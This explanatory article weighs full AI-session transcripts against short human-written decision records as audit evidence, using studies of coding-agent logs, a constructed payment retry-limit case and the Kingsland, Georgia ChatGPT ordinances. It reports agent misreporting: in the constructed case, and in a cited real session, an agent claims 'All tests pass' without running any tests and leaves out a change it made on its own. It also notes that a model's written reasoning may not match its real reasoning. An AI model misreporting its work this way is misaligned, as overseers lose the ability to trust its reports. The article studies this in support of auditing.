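# Full transcripts and short decision records as evidence for auditing AI-assisted decisions

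## What the two kinds of record contain and what an auditor asks of them

An AI-assisted decision is a choice that a person or organisation makes with help from an AI system. An engineer might ask an AI which database to build on, or a council officer might ask one to compare designs for a road junction. Months later, after a fault, a complaint or a lawsuit, someone else may have to work out how the choice was made. Two kinds of record can help. The transcript is the full log of the session with the AI. The decision record is a short account, written by the person responsible, of what they chose and why. Each contains information that the other leaves out.

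An auditor here is anyone who later examines a decision without having taken part in it: a reviewer, an inspector, a court, a journalist, or a second AI system that monitors the first. This is wider than the usual sense. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. A judge or a journalist works less formally but starts from the same records and wants to know much the same things.

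### What is in each record

AI agents have made transcripts longer. A chatbot answers a question and stops. The same glossary defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of a goal "with little to no human oversight". It has a language model, which produces text, and a harness, the software that carries out the model's instructions and feeds back the results. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the agent's work as a three-step loop: gather context, take an action, observe the outcome. A coding agent fixing a bug will open some files, change a line, run a test, read the error and repeat the loop.

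All of this goes into the transcript. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Engineers also call it a trace or a trajectory. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 such transcripts from open-source programmers who agreed to log their sessions with coding agents. They contain 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly 13 prompts and 110 tool calls a session. More than 45% of the calls were terminal commands, and most of the rest read or edited files.

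An auditor should not give every part of a transcript the same weight, because the parts have different authors. Software automatically records the action log, which contains the files read, the commands run, and the output that came back. The agent chooses the actions but does not write the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) relied on this in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a study of 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat, to check what agents wrote about their work against the log.

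Reasoning text, also known as chain of thought, is the working that a model writes before or between its actions. There is often little of it to read, although it seems the obvious place to find out why an agent did something. Baumann and colleagues have reasoning text for about 6,600 of their sessions, a little over a third. In the earlier release, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found it in only 11.5% of sessions, with a median length of 40 characters, which suggests that the programmers' tools had saved summaries instead of the working itself.

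The self-report is the closing message in which the agent tells the user what it did. It is the part people read, and it is short. In the same study, the median session had 59 actions and the median self-report contained four claims.

A decision record is separate from the transcript. It sets out the decision, the reasons, the alternatives and the expected consequences. Software teams call theirs architecture decision records (ADRs), and public bodies issue a similar document called a statement of reasons. No software produces a decision record as a by-product of the work, so one exists only if the person responsible writes it.

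### A constructed example: the retry limit

The following case is constructed, and no real company or session lies behind it.

A payment service sends each charge to a card processor and tries again if the processor doesn't answer in time. The retry limit is the number of further attempts the service makes before it shows the customer an error. If the limit is too low, brief network faults lead to lost sales, and if it is too high, the service sends too many requests to a processor that is already struggling. The limit is currently five, and each attempt waits ten seconds for an answer.

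An engineer opens a session with a coding agent. The engineer's request mentions that the refunds team next door uses three retries and that three is probably right here too, and asks the agent to check this and make the change. The transcript runs to 64 entries. These are six of them:

| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | The engineer's request, with three as the likely limit |
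| 9 | File read | Settings file: `retry_limit: 5`, `attempt_timeout: 10s` |
| 17 | Command and output | Query of September's failed charges: retries rescued 2,150, of which 2,064 (96%) had gone through by the third retry |
| 23 | Reasoning text | One attempt and three retries at ten seconds each make 40 seconds; the checkout page stops waiting after 30; five seconds each would fit |
| 31 | File edit | `retry_limit: 3`, `attempt_timeout: 5s` |
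| 38 | Command and output | Search of the test files for the word "retry": six matches |

Entry 64 is the agent's self-report:

> I've lowered the retry limit from 5 to 3. September's data supports this, since 96% of rescued charges had succeeded by the third retry. All tests pass.

The agent ran no tests and only searched the test files, at entry 38. This detail is based on a real session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand. That session ended with the claim that all tests passed, but its log contained searches through the test files and no test run. The constructed self-report also leaves out the second change at entry 31, which halved the time each attempt waits for an answer.

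That afternoon the engineer, who has read the self-report but not the log, writes a decision record:

> We will retry a failed charge at most three times, down from five. In September, 96% of the charges that succeeded on a retry had done so by the third. We considered keeping five retries, which can leave a charge unresolved for a minute, and cutting to one, which would lose sales in every brief network fault. We expect to lose about three payments a day that a fourth or fifth retry would have collected. I made this decision and will look at it again in January.

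The option of a single retry came up in a phone call between the engineer and the head of customer support and does not appear in the transcript.

Two weeks later, customers start to complain that they have paid twice. The processor sometimes takes seven seconds to approve a charge. The service would have waited under the old setting, but now it times out after five seconds and sends the charge again. The processor in this example does not detect the duplicate.

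### Five questions

The auditor who takes up the complaints asks what the engineer and the agent did, what evidence they acted on, which alternatives they weighed, who decided, and whether the choice was made for the stated reason.

The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has a partly similar rule for financial auditors. Paragraph 6 of its documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires an audit file to contain the procedures performed, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached, along with who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The paragraph doesn't require the file to include rejected alternatives or to show whether the recorded reason was the real one.

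The transcript is much better evidence of what happened, because entry 31 shows both changes. An auditor who had just the decision record would learn only about the lower retry limit, which should make double charges rarer, and would look elsewhere for their cause.

The decision record gives the 96% figure as evidence, and the transcript also has the query that produced it. The auditor can rerun that query and can also notice that September's charges had ten seconds per attempt, which the engineer missed. The figure describes the system as it was before entry 31, so it is weak support for three retries of five seconds each.

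The auditor needs both records to see which alternatives were considered. The transcript has the agent's arithmetic about the timeout, which the decision record lacks, and the decision record has the single retry from the phone call. Better logging would close only part of this gap. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions, as well as its actions. Such logs would include whatever the agent considered and dropped, but not a conversation between two people.

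Who decided depends on which decision the auditor means. The engineer proposed the retry limit, the agent checked it, and the engineer put their name to it. The agent chose the timeout alone. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies choices of this sort, such as an agent dropping incomplete records from a dataset and so changing the population that the analysis describes. It argues that such a choice may be reasonable and still be one the user ought to judge. In the retry case, the transcript shows that the agent chose the timeout, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the engineer looked at the edit before accepting it, or had the authority to approve it. The decision record at least identifies a person who answers for the retry limit, but nobody answers for the timeout.

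The last question is the hardest. According to the decision record, the engineer chose three because of September's data. According to the transcript, the engineer had named three and mentioned the refunds team at entry 1, before the agent queried anything. The data may therefore be a post hoc rationale, a reason composed after the decision that did not drive it. It may also have been a real test, and the engineer would have dropped three if the figures had come out badly. The order of events raises the suspicion of a post hoc rationale but cannot settle it, because it does not show what the engineer would have done with different figures. The same problem applies to the agent's own choices, and the agent's reasoning text does not solve it. The *Singapore Consensus* companion report cites research by Anthropic in which models' written reasoning did not always match the reasoning that produced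 their answers.

### Completeness, accuracy and usability

The two kinds of record should be compared on three separate properties. A record is complete if it holds everything relevant that happened. It is accurate if what it holds is true. It is usable if an auditor can find and understand what matters in the time available.

The retry transcript is a complete and accurate record of the session, so it includes the agent's false statement, "All tests pass". Anthropic's guide gives a similar example, in which a flight-booking agent may announce at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight. The booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. The engineer's decision record has the opposite fault, because its account of September's data is correct but omits the one change that caused the harm.

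A record is also incomplete if it mentions work without explaining it. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote two test scripts with different purposes while repairing a piece of web software. Its report mentioned a test with a fake database program but did not identify the two scripts or explain what each was for. A reader would know that some testing had happened but not what the agent had tested.

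Transcripts are hard to use. The *Singapore Consensus* companion report distinguishes auditability, whether anyone can reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, whether anyone can understand them. An auditor's time is also limited. Sun and colleagues point out that the evidence for a single decision is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an overseer who must process actions and outputs that agents generate faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Even in the short retry transcript, the new timeout appears at entry 31 and the reasoning behind it at entry 23, and no entry mentions the risk of charging customers twice.

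A record's usefulness also depends on what the auditor already knows. Someone investigating double charges knows the symptom and can search 64 entries for anything to do with timing. A colleague reading the same entries before release has a much harder job, with no idea what might be wrong. For this reason, the PCAOB standard defines the reader as an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work, who must be able to understand from the file what the original auditors did and concluded.

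Having an AI condense the transcript can make it much shorter. In the sessions that Xu and colleagues measured, everything visible in the terminal averaged about 25,500 characters, the agents' accumulated reports about 6,600, and a structured summary about 3,000. But an AI summary is a third kind of record. It is short like a decision record, but it is written by an AI, like the agent's own messages in the transcript. Its accuracy has to be measured, and no person vouches for it. A summary made from the transcript would also omit the phone call, because the transcript doesn't record it. If the engineer had pasted the self-report into a file and signed it, the result would have looked like a decision record but contained nothing the engineer had thought about.

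There are three main positions on what to keep. The first is to keep the full transcript. *AI Sessions*, a catalogue of archiving tools, takes this position for research software, arguing that the prompts behind a piece of code matter as much as the code and preserve reasoning that never reaches the documentation. The second is to rely on a short decision record written by the person who decides, because a later reader will finish a page and because someone then has to answer for the reasons on it. The third is to keep both and link each claim in the short record to the transcript passage that supports it.

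## The case for keeping full transcripts

In the retry example, the engineer wrote the decision record after the session ended and chose what to include. Supporters of full transcripts see both as weaknesses. Software records a transcript during the work, before anyone knows how the decision will turn out, and keeps the embarrassing parts. The supporters include software developers who want to store sessions with their code, companies that sell tools for storing them, and campaigners for open government.

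### What the supporters want to keep

Developers save each change to their code as a commit, a snapshot with a short message attached, usually in a system called Git. *The Transcript Remembers What the Commit Message Forgot*, a developer's essay, describes how little of an AI session a commit records. In its example, a developer rejects an agent's first approach because it would break another program that the agent didn't know about. A second approach fails halfway, when a test shows that the code depends on an older version of something else. They settle on a third that neither would have picked at the start. After two hours of work, the commit contains the finished code and one line about the login system. Someone who later finds the code ugly and rewrites it using the first approach will break the other program.

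The transcript records the rejected approaches, the reasons they failed, and who proposed what. According to the essay, the moments when a developer stops the agent and explains why are especially valuable. Colleagues may have known the explanation for years without writing it down, because nobody needed to be told.

Teams could put some of this in an architecture decision record, but they write those records about large choices, such as which database to use. The essay argues that most later questions are about small choices, such as why a function takes a parameter it doesn't seem to need. It gives no source for its claim that there are ten times as many small decisions as architectural ones, but it is surely right that nobody will write a page about each small one.

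The five-second timeout in the retry case was a small choice of this kind. The engineer hadn't noticed it, and an author can only record the choices they know about. This is probably the best argument for transcripts, because it applies even when the author is honest. It gets stronger as people delegate more. The essay cites research by Anthropic on its coding agent, in which users made about 70% of the planning decisions and the agent made roughly 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

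If a team tries to move to a new payments system and gives up, it may never commit any code, and the transcript may be the only record of the attempt. Few people would read megabytes of logs to find it, but a language model can index them so that a developer can ask whether anyone has tried the move and open the right session. Even logs that nobody can use well today are worth keeping, because better tools can summarize them again later, which isn't possible if only the old summary survives.

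The essay still proposes deleting the raw sessions on a schedule and keeping only the decisions that software extracted from them, because an archive of how everyone works can also be used to watch and rank employees. This may be a sensible compromise for a software team, but an auditor would have only a machine-written summary and nothing to check it against.

In *Your Agent Sessions Belong in Your Codebase*, Scarlett wants the unedited session stored next to the code by default. Scarlett works for Entire, which makes software for storing sessions, so the company gains if readers agree. Many developers told Scarlett that they wanted to track their sessions but not keep them in the same place as the code. Some had made mistakes or been rude to the agent, and others thought the sessions too private. Entire's software can store sessions separately and removes secrets by default, and Scarlett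 at first wanted to advertise this more prominently. A colleague thought developers would get over the discomfort, and Scarlett came to agree. The article applies the Royal Society's motto, which it translates as "take nobody's word for it", to agents.

The media lawyer Steve Zansberg makes the case for open-government advocates in *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), published by the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition. He argues that because a chatbot's output depends partly on the prompt, the public is entitled to see the prompts officials use, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to form a policy. Through records requests, reporters in Washington state found that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham, asking the state for money for a Native American tribe, came word for word from ChatGPT. Other public bodies,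 including the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, have refused such requests, and no court has yet published a ruling on whether public-records laws cover these chats.

### The Kingsland transcripts

The fullest example comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. In autumn 2026 the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, many were still searching when Hsieh published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent the whole history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh describes them in *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026).

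Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. On 23 December 2025 he gave ChatGPT rules that had been under consideration in DeKalb County and typed, "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and went on to write and edit most of the final document, including its standards for water and noise. Before the council voted on 9 March 2026, one member said of the ordinance, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work". The council passed it 3–0, with one member absent.

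Eleven days later a businessman, Kirk Tovey, asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could hold data centres. According to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, and Kingsland had passed its ordinance without one. Spell learned of this in April, when he met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a river conservation group. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

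By early May the city was proposing to suspend the ordinance for 90 days, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), and Spell had apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight". Tovey withdrew the application on 4 May, days after the commander of a nearby submarine base had asked the city to wait, according to The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026). Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026) reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

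The public record and the transcripts overlap less than one might expect:

| Question | Ordinance, vote and public notice | What the transcripts add |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Spell submitted it; one council member didn't know who the author was | ChatGPT wrote most of it, starting from DeKalb County's proposed rules |
| How did the city make it? | The council passed it 3–0 on 9 March | One prompt on 23 December produced the first draft in under a minute |
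| What about the hearing? | In May, Spell apologised for an unintentional oversight | In April, he asked for wording that didn't sound as if the city had broken the law |

An auditor could have found the ordinance's main defects without the transcripts. The ordinance confined large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, and comparing it with the city's code would have shown that Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. The missing hearing was also public knowledge long before Hsieh's report. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) mentioned in May that critics thought the process might have broken state public-meeting laws.

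The transcripts were much more useful for showing who had proposed what. The clearest case is an ordinance about backflow, in which dirty water runs back into clean pipes. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of Hsieh's report, describes the session from October 2025. Spell asked for a draft. ChatGPT wrote one, then offered to turn it into a full ordinance, add a resolution setting fees and write a guide for staff. Spell said yes each time, and the session took about three minutes. Two weeks later, the city approved the package almost unchanged. The water superintendent has since told Hsieh that one of its charges, a $25 annual registration fee, should have been a one-time fee. The adopted text includes the fee, but the transcript also shows that ChatGPT proposed the fee resolution.

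The most quoted line in the transcripts, Spell's request to reword the email, doesn't show whether he thought the city had broken the law. He may have believed it had and wanted to disguise that, or believed it hadn't and disliked a draft that seemed to admit otherwise. He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary, which fits the second reading, but he said so after the fact. The prompt does show that he was thinking about legal exposure on the day he heard about the hearing, which no one could have learned from the notice in May.

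Spell disputes that ChatGPT was running the city. Kingsland has a small staff, and he often does work that a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer would do elsewhere. He told Hsieh that the chatbot took over grunt work and let him get out to help manage construction projects. He also said that people review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's output as is when it needs no changes.

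Hsieh compared ChatGPT's drafts with the texts the city adopted and was not convinced. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) points to an anti-discrimination policy that came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed. It treats the short sessions as evidence that human oversight failed. That goes too far, because a session's length shows only how long the drafting took. Spell and his staff had two weeks to read the backflow package after the three-minute drafting session, and the transcript can't show whether they did. A text may also pass unchanged because its reviewers were happy with it.

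The better evidence that the review wasn't careful came from interviews. The superintendent spotted the mistaken fee when Hsieh asked about it. When Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied, in effect, that one would have to ask ChatGPT. Hsieh needed the transcripts to know which questions to ask, but they didn't contain the answers.

Kingsland was also unusual in sending everything. The governments that sent a few screenshots had chosen which chats to show, so their transcripts were as selective as any memo. Even a full export would not include chats that the account's owner had deleted or held elsewhere.

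### What a transcript leaves out

A complete transcript of a session still has several gaps:

- **Why the person asked.** A request for help may come from someone who is stuck, someone checking finished work, or someone who wants backing for a choice they have already made.
- **What they made of the reply.** They may have read it closely, skimmed it or accepted it unread. "Yes" is compatible with all three.
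- **What people said or thought away from the keyboard.** In the retry case this includes the phone call about a single retry. In Kingsland it includes most of the eleven weeks between the first draft and the vote.
- **Work done without the AI.** If Spell's export had contained nothing about some ordinance, that would not show that he wrote it himself.

In *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026) try to fill some of these gaps by describing an exchange with an AI in five parts: the state of the work beforehand, the request, the answer, the user's assessment of the answer, and the state of the work afterwards. An ordinary chat log has only the request and the answer. Two students could therefore leave nearly identical logs even if one fixed errors and reran the code after each reply, while the other pasted in answers without trying anything between replies.

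The researchers built software that records more of the exchange and used it in a university computing course with 35 students and four assignments, giving 140 student-assignment pairs. The software captured about 800 exchanges with an AI assistant. The researchers also had the students' notebooks, files that hold code together with its output. In 37 of the pairs, the student was supposed to have access to the assistant but never used it. The chat logs for all 37 are blank, but the notebooks show that some students had done well alone while others had got little of their code to run. On each assignment, the researchers classed three to five students as struggling without seeking help. Counting exchanges was also uninformative, since the count had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of code sections a student ran successfully.

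The study covered one course, and the researchers counted code as successful if it ran without an error, even though such code can still be incorrect. They also found no consistent examples of students who only paste in answers. But the study shows that different situations can produce identical logs, and that a second source can help tell them apart.

Coding agents close part of the gap, because their action logs include the files and test results that a chat log lacks. More logging would help further and can add little delay. Taufer and colleagues' software added no more than 25 milliseconds to an exchange. In the retry case, more logging could record that the engineer opened the edit at entry 31, and perhaps for how long, but not whether they understood it.

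### The objection that sessions are scrap

Many developers don't want to keep AI sessions with their code. When a large group of developers debated this online in March 2026, a common objection was that a session is intermediate output, full of wrong turns and discarded code that make the useful parts hard to find. One participant compared storing it to making a commit for every line. Another pointed out that mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave the failed sketches in a notebook. Several instead work out a written plan with the AI, correct it until they are satisfied, let the agent carry it out, and commit the plan with the code.

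Supporters of keeping sessions replied that a later developer wants the failed sketches when some code looks wrong and its author has left the company, to find out whether the author chose the approach deliberately or took the first thing that worked. A plan may not help, because the exact requirements often emerge from corrections late in the session, and some developers found that their plans were out of date by the time the code was finished. Supporters added that an AI could search the messy transcripts, but the sceptics doubted this too, since models also do worse when given a lot of irrelevant text.

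The objection is a stronger argument against making colleagues read transcripts than against keeping them. A developer extending the code mostly needs the result, but an auditor wants to know which alternatives were considered, and the wrong turns are evidence of that. The agent's arithmetic about the timeout in the retry session, for example, is working that a tidy engineer would throw away. Reviewers may struggle to find faults in a long log, and an AI's written reasoning can mislead them, but those are reasons to read a transcript carefully. Transcripts don't have to clutter the code either, because they can be stored separately from it, as one developer in the debate does with every session and as Entire's customers can.

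A harder objection from the same debate is that an auditor may not be able to tell whether a transcript belongs to the code it came with. A developer with something to hide could work in one session, run a cleaner one afterwards, and store only the second transcript. That transcript would accurately record the second session but wouldn't show how the decision was made. This would be more difficult if the employer's systems saved every session automatically, because the first would be saved too.

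## The case for a short record written by the person who decides

A developer who repeats a session and stores the cleaner transcript instead of the original can mislead an auditor without stating a false reason. A decision record makes this harder because its author has to say what they chose and why, and sign it. The author can still lie, but the auditor then has a specific claim to test and a person to question.

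The record is also short. An auditor can read a one-page record in two or three minutes, while the log of a coding session takes far longer. Someone checking forty decisions could read all the records in a morning and then choose which logs to open.

A good record states what has to be true for the choice to be right. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues point out in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) that designs often rest on mistaken predictions about how the product will perform in use. Designers who write their predictions down can compare them with what happens. The engineer in the retry case expected to lose about three payments a day. If the service loses thirty, the reasoning was wrong somewhere, and the record shows where to start looking. A transcript may contain predictions too, but the auditor has to guess which ones the engineer relied on.

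Writing the record may also improve the decision. Garg (2026), in *Context Anchoring*, describes keeping notes on choices made during AI coding sessions and sometimes finding that a reason was weaker than it had seemed once he tried to write it down. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, argues that the writing may be worth more than the record itself, especially in groups, because a document that matters brings disagreements into the open. Andrew Harmel-Law makes a similar argument in InfoQ's *How Lightweight ADRs and Architectural Advice Forums Can Support Architectural Decisions* (2026). These are the opinions of practitioners who like the method, and none of them measured the effect, but it is plausible that writing reasons down exposes some of the bad ones.

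### The form of an ADR

Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) to help developers who join a project and find a decision that puzzles them. Without the reasons, they can only accept or reverse it blindly. Accepting too many decisions this way makes a team afraid to change anything, and reversing one may break something the team hasn't tested yet. Nygard argued that long design documents don't help because nobody reads or updates them.

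Nygard's answer was a numbered text file for each important decision, one or two pages long, stored with the code and written as if to a future developer. It has five parts:

1. The title is a short noun phrase.
2. The context describes the pressures on the decision, including political and social ones, in neutral language.
3. The decision is a full sentence that begins "We will".
4. The status is "proposed" until the people with a stake in the project agree, and then "accepted".
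5. The consequences include the bad ones as well as the good.

If the team later changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded. The 2026 article is stricter and says a team should never edit a record after accepting it. This rule is very useful to an auditor, who usually needs to know what the team decided on a particular day rather than what it thinks now.

Other templates ask for more or less. Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026), in *One Size Fits All?*, compared five:

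| Template | Year | Usual length | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyree and Akerman | 2005 | One or two pages | Detailed reasons and implications |
| Nygard | 2011 | Three to five short paragraphs | A minimal log of decisions |
| arc42 | 2012 | Many sections | The whole architecture |
| Y-statement | 2013 | One sentence | A summary of the decision |
| MADR | 2018 | One page | Options, with their pros and cons |

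Two of the researchers rated all five templates and shortlisted Nygard's template and MADR. They then had 33 software engineering students document two decisions a week apart, one with each template. Each template's score combined how quickly students finished, how often they looked at the instructions, whether they could identify the main fields, how objective they found the template and whether they would recommend it. Nygard's template had a median score of about 0.8 out of 1, compared with 0.7 for MADR. But several students thought MADR explained the reasons better. The experiment tested people writing records, not people reading them months later, so an auditor might reasonably prefer MADR.

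Nygard's template has no field for rejected alternatives or for the name of the person who decided. The 2026 article recommends listing every serious alternative, how confident the team is, and what changes in circumstances should make it reconsider. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) adds that ADRs have no place for the authority or rule behind a decision, the limits of what it settles, or how to challenge it. These gaps may matter little to a software team that can revisit its own choices, but they would matter to someone affected by a council's decision.

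### The retry limit as an ADR

Below is a fuller record of the constructed retry decision, with added fields for the decider, the alternatives, the evidence, the conditions and the AI's part. In this version, the engineer opens the edited settings file but doesn't read the rest of the log, then writes the record before releasing the change.

> **ADR 31: Retry limit and timeout for card charges**
>
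> **Decided by:** J. Marsh, payments engineer, 8 October
>
> **Status:** Proposed. I will accept this once I have the processor's response times.
>
> **Context:** We retry a failed charge up to five times and wait ten seconds for each answer. A charge can stay unresolved for a minute, but the checkout page stops waiting after 30 seconds. Retries save sales during brief network faults, but too many add load to a processor that is already having trouble.
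>
> **Decision:** We will retry at most three times and wait five seconds for each answer, for a total of 20 seconds.
>
> **Alternatives:** Keeping five retries would be too slow for the checkout page. A single retry, which I discussed by phone with the head of customer support, would lose sales in every brief fault. Three retries with a ten-second wait would take 40 seconds, still too long.
>
> **Evidence:** In September, 2,150 charges went through on a retry, 2,064 of them (96%) by the third. Each attempt had ten seconds, so fewer may go through with five.
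>
> **What has to be true:** The processor must answer nearly every charge within five seconds. I haven't checked this, or what happens if an approval arrives after we stop waiting.
>
> **The AI's part:** I suggested three retries because the refunds team uses three. A coding agent then queried the September data, chose the five-second wait on its own and edited the settings. I have read the edit. The agent reports that all tests pass, but I haven't run them.
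>
> **Consequences:** Customers get an answer sooner, and the processor receives at most four requests per charge instead of six. We expect to lose about three payments a day that a fourth or fifth retry would have collected. I will review this in January, or sooner if complaints rise.

The record makes the engineer responsible for the timeout, whereas nobody was responsible for it in the original case. It also separates what the engineer checked from what the agent only reported, so the false claim about the tests still appears, but nobody has vouched for it. The most valuable field is probably the one on what has to be true. The change stays a proposal until somebody asks for the processor's response times, and anyone who does will learn that it sometimes takes seven seconds.

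This all depends on the engineer opening the settings file, since the agent's self-report didn't mention the timeout.

Software can check that a record has the right fields but not whether the answers are good. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three sample records, each with one fault. A standard format check caught every version with a required field deleted and none of the others, and it accepted a record in which the rule, the scope and the limits were all blank. Brandes also examined 25 real records, published statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting posts or accounts, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule.

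### Why earlier attempts failed

Since about 1970, researchers have been trying to get designers to write down their reasons, which they call design rationale. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, believed that design problems have no objective test for settling disagreements, so designers should document the argument. With Werner Kunz he devised the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which Fischer and colleagues describe as a method rather than software. In IBIS, a question is called an issue and its possible answers are called positions, each with arguments for and against it. Choosing a position resolves the issue. In the retry case, the issue would be how many times to retry, with one, three and five as positions.

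In the 1970s, IBIS projects were set up for the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities and the West German parliament, among others. According to Fischer and colleagues, none got past the pilot stage, although most were well funded.

*Questions, Options, and Criteria*, by MacLean, Young and colleagues, describes a later notation meant to help designers reason about a design and explain it to the people who would maintain it. The designer writes down a question, the options, and the criteria for choosing between them. For the retry limit, the criteria might be rescued payments, the customer's wait and the load on the processor.

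Fischer and colleagues report that a physician they hired to use an improved version of IBIS full time produced the equivalent of 500 pages on health policy in 11 weeks, but in that case the documentation was the product. Two classes of about 20 students, using the same system while designing a shopping centre, recorded their reasons happily until they started to draw the buildings. After that it was practically impossible to get them to continue. The researchers then had two other students do the recording for a design group, but the designers became unable or unwilling to talk to the recorders at the same stage.

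That is a bad time to stop, because designers are then making the detailed choices, but it is understandable. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* explains that the designer already knows why the thing works as it does, so writing down the reasons is dull work that mostly benefits somebody else.

Horner and Atwood asked in *Design Rationale* (2006) why so many more papers described systems for recording rationale than described successes. One of their answers is that writers can't tell what a future reader will need, so they never learn whether the effort was worthwhile. Designers also forget what they considered if they write afterwards, but writing during the work interrupts it. The review *Design rationale* (2008) found that many and perhaps most research projects in the field had received little or no empirical evaluation. After more than thirty years, nobody knew whether the benefits justified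 the effort.

ADRs take much less work to write than IBIS maps because they need no special notation and cover only important decisions. But the benefit still goes mostly to later readers, so many teams would probably try them and stop.

### How software projects use ADRs

Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for public projects with architecture decision records. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), which reuses their data, they looked for text files with suitable words in the contents and the file path, then checked the results by hand. They found 921 projects, a tiny share of the many millions on the site. The number was growing every year, but about half of the projects had only one to five records. The search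 would have missed records in private projects or on company wikis, so use inside companies could be quite different.

de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, analysed the 5,800 records in these projects, or about six per project. Around 63% had the status "accepted" from the day someone added them. The researchers conclude that these teams skipped the deliberation that ADRs are supposed to capture. That may be too harsh, since a team could have argued for weeks in meetings before adding the file. But an auditor can't see that argument in the record, and can't easily rule out a post hoc rationale either. The study also compared features of the records, such as length and how often they changed, with measures of project quality, such as signs of badly structured code and the time taken to resolve reported problems. The correlations were mostly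 small.

*Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) provides some evidence on whether records go stale. The researchers collected 1,060 ADRs from 36 projects, an average of about 29 each, so these projects were heavier users of ADRs. Teams had superseded 66 of the records. Another 283 had no status that the researchers' software could read, which makes it harder to tell whether those decisions still apply.

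The researchers looked for accepted records that depended on a decision the team had since reversed, and they found only two or three. But they searched for dependencies without an explicit link in just 30 of the 66 cases, and they didn't test whether records still matched the code. *Lore* (2026) asserts that ADRs routinely stop matching the code because developers have to update them by hand, but it is promoting a rival format.

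It is more worrying for auditors that some records in the study left out earlier decisions they depended on. In a sample of 60 records, the researchers looked for premises, meaning earlier decisions whose reversal would force the team to review the later one. Of the 58 premises they could classify, 16 were unwritten. For example, one record for a British government publishing tool is about storing every edition of a document in the application's own database. It omits the earlier decision to keep a local data store, without which this choice would make no sense. Two AI models did the labelling, and a person who checked 32 of the labels agreed with 30.

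AI may be able to fill some of these gaps. When the researchers gave models a record and a list of earlier records, GLM-5.3 found 87% of the premises, and 74% of its suggestions were correct. That is accurate enough for a tool that suggests what to check after a team reverses a decision, but not for one that makes decisions.

The evidence that architecture decision records (ADRs) help later readers is thin. *Architecture Decision Records in Practice* (Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-month study that introduced ADRs to two teams at a Swedish engineering company. The researchers surveyed six people beforehand and nine afterwards. On a four-point scale, average satisfaction with how the teams documented decisions rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Seven of the nine said they had used the records, and one developer liked no longer having to remember decisions. The study was too short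 to show whether new colleagues needed fewer meetings to get started.

Nygard reported in 2011 that the six to ten developers who had rotated through his company's projects all appreciated the context the records gave them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they understood the system any better. A stronger test would be to ask two groups the same questions about an old decision, show the records to only one group, and compare their answers.

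### Living documents for AI sessions

AI assistants change who benefits from written records. An agent may start a new session without any information from the previous one, so a developer who records a decision on Monday can benefit from that record on Tuesday.

Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, noticed that developers keep AI conversations open for too long because the reasons for their decisions are recorded nowhere else. In Garg's experience, the assistant loses the reasons before it loses the decisions. It may correctly name the database the team chose but propose a design that suits the one the team rejected.

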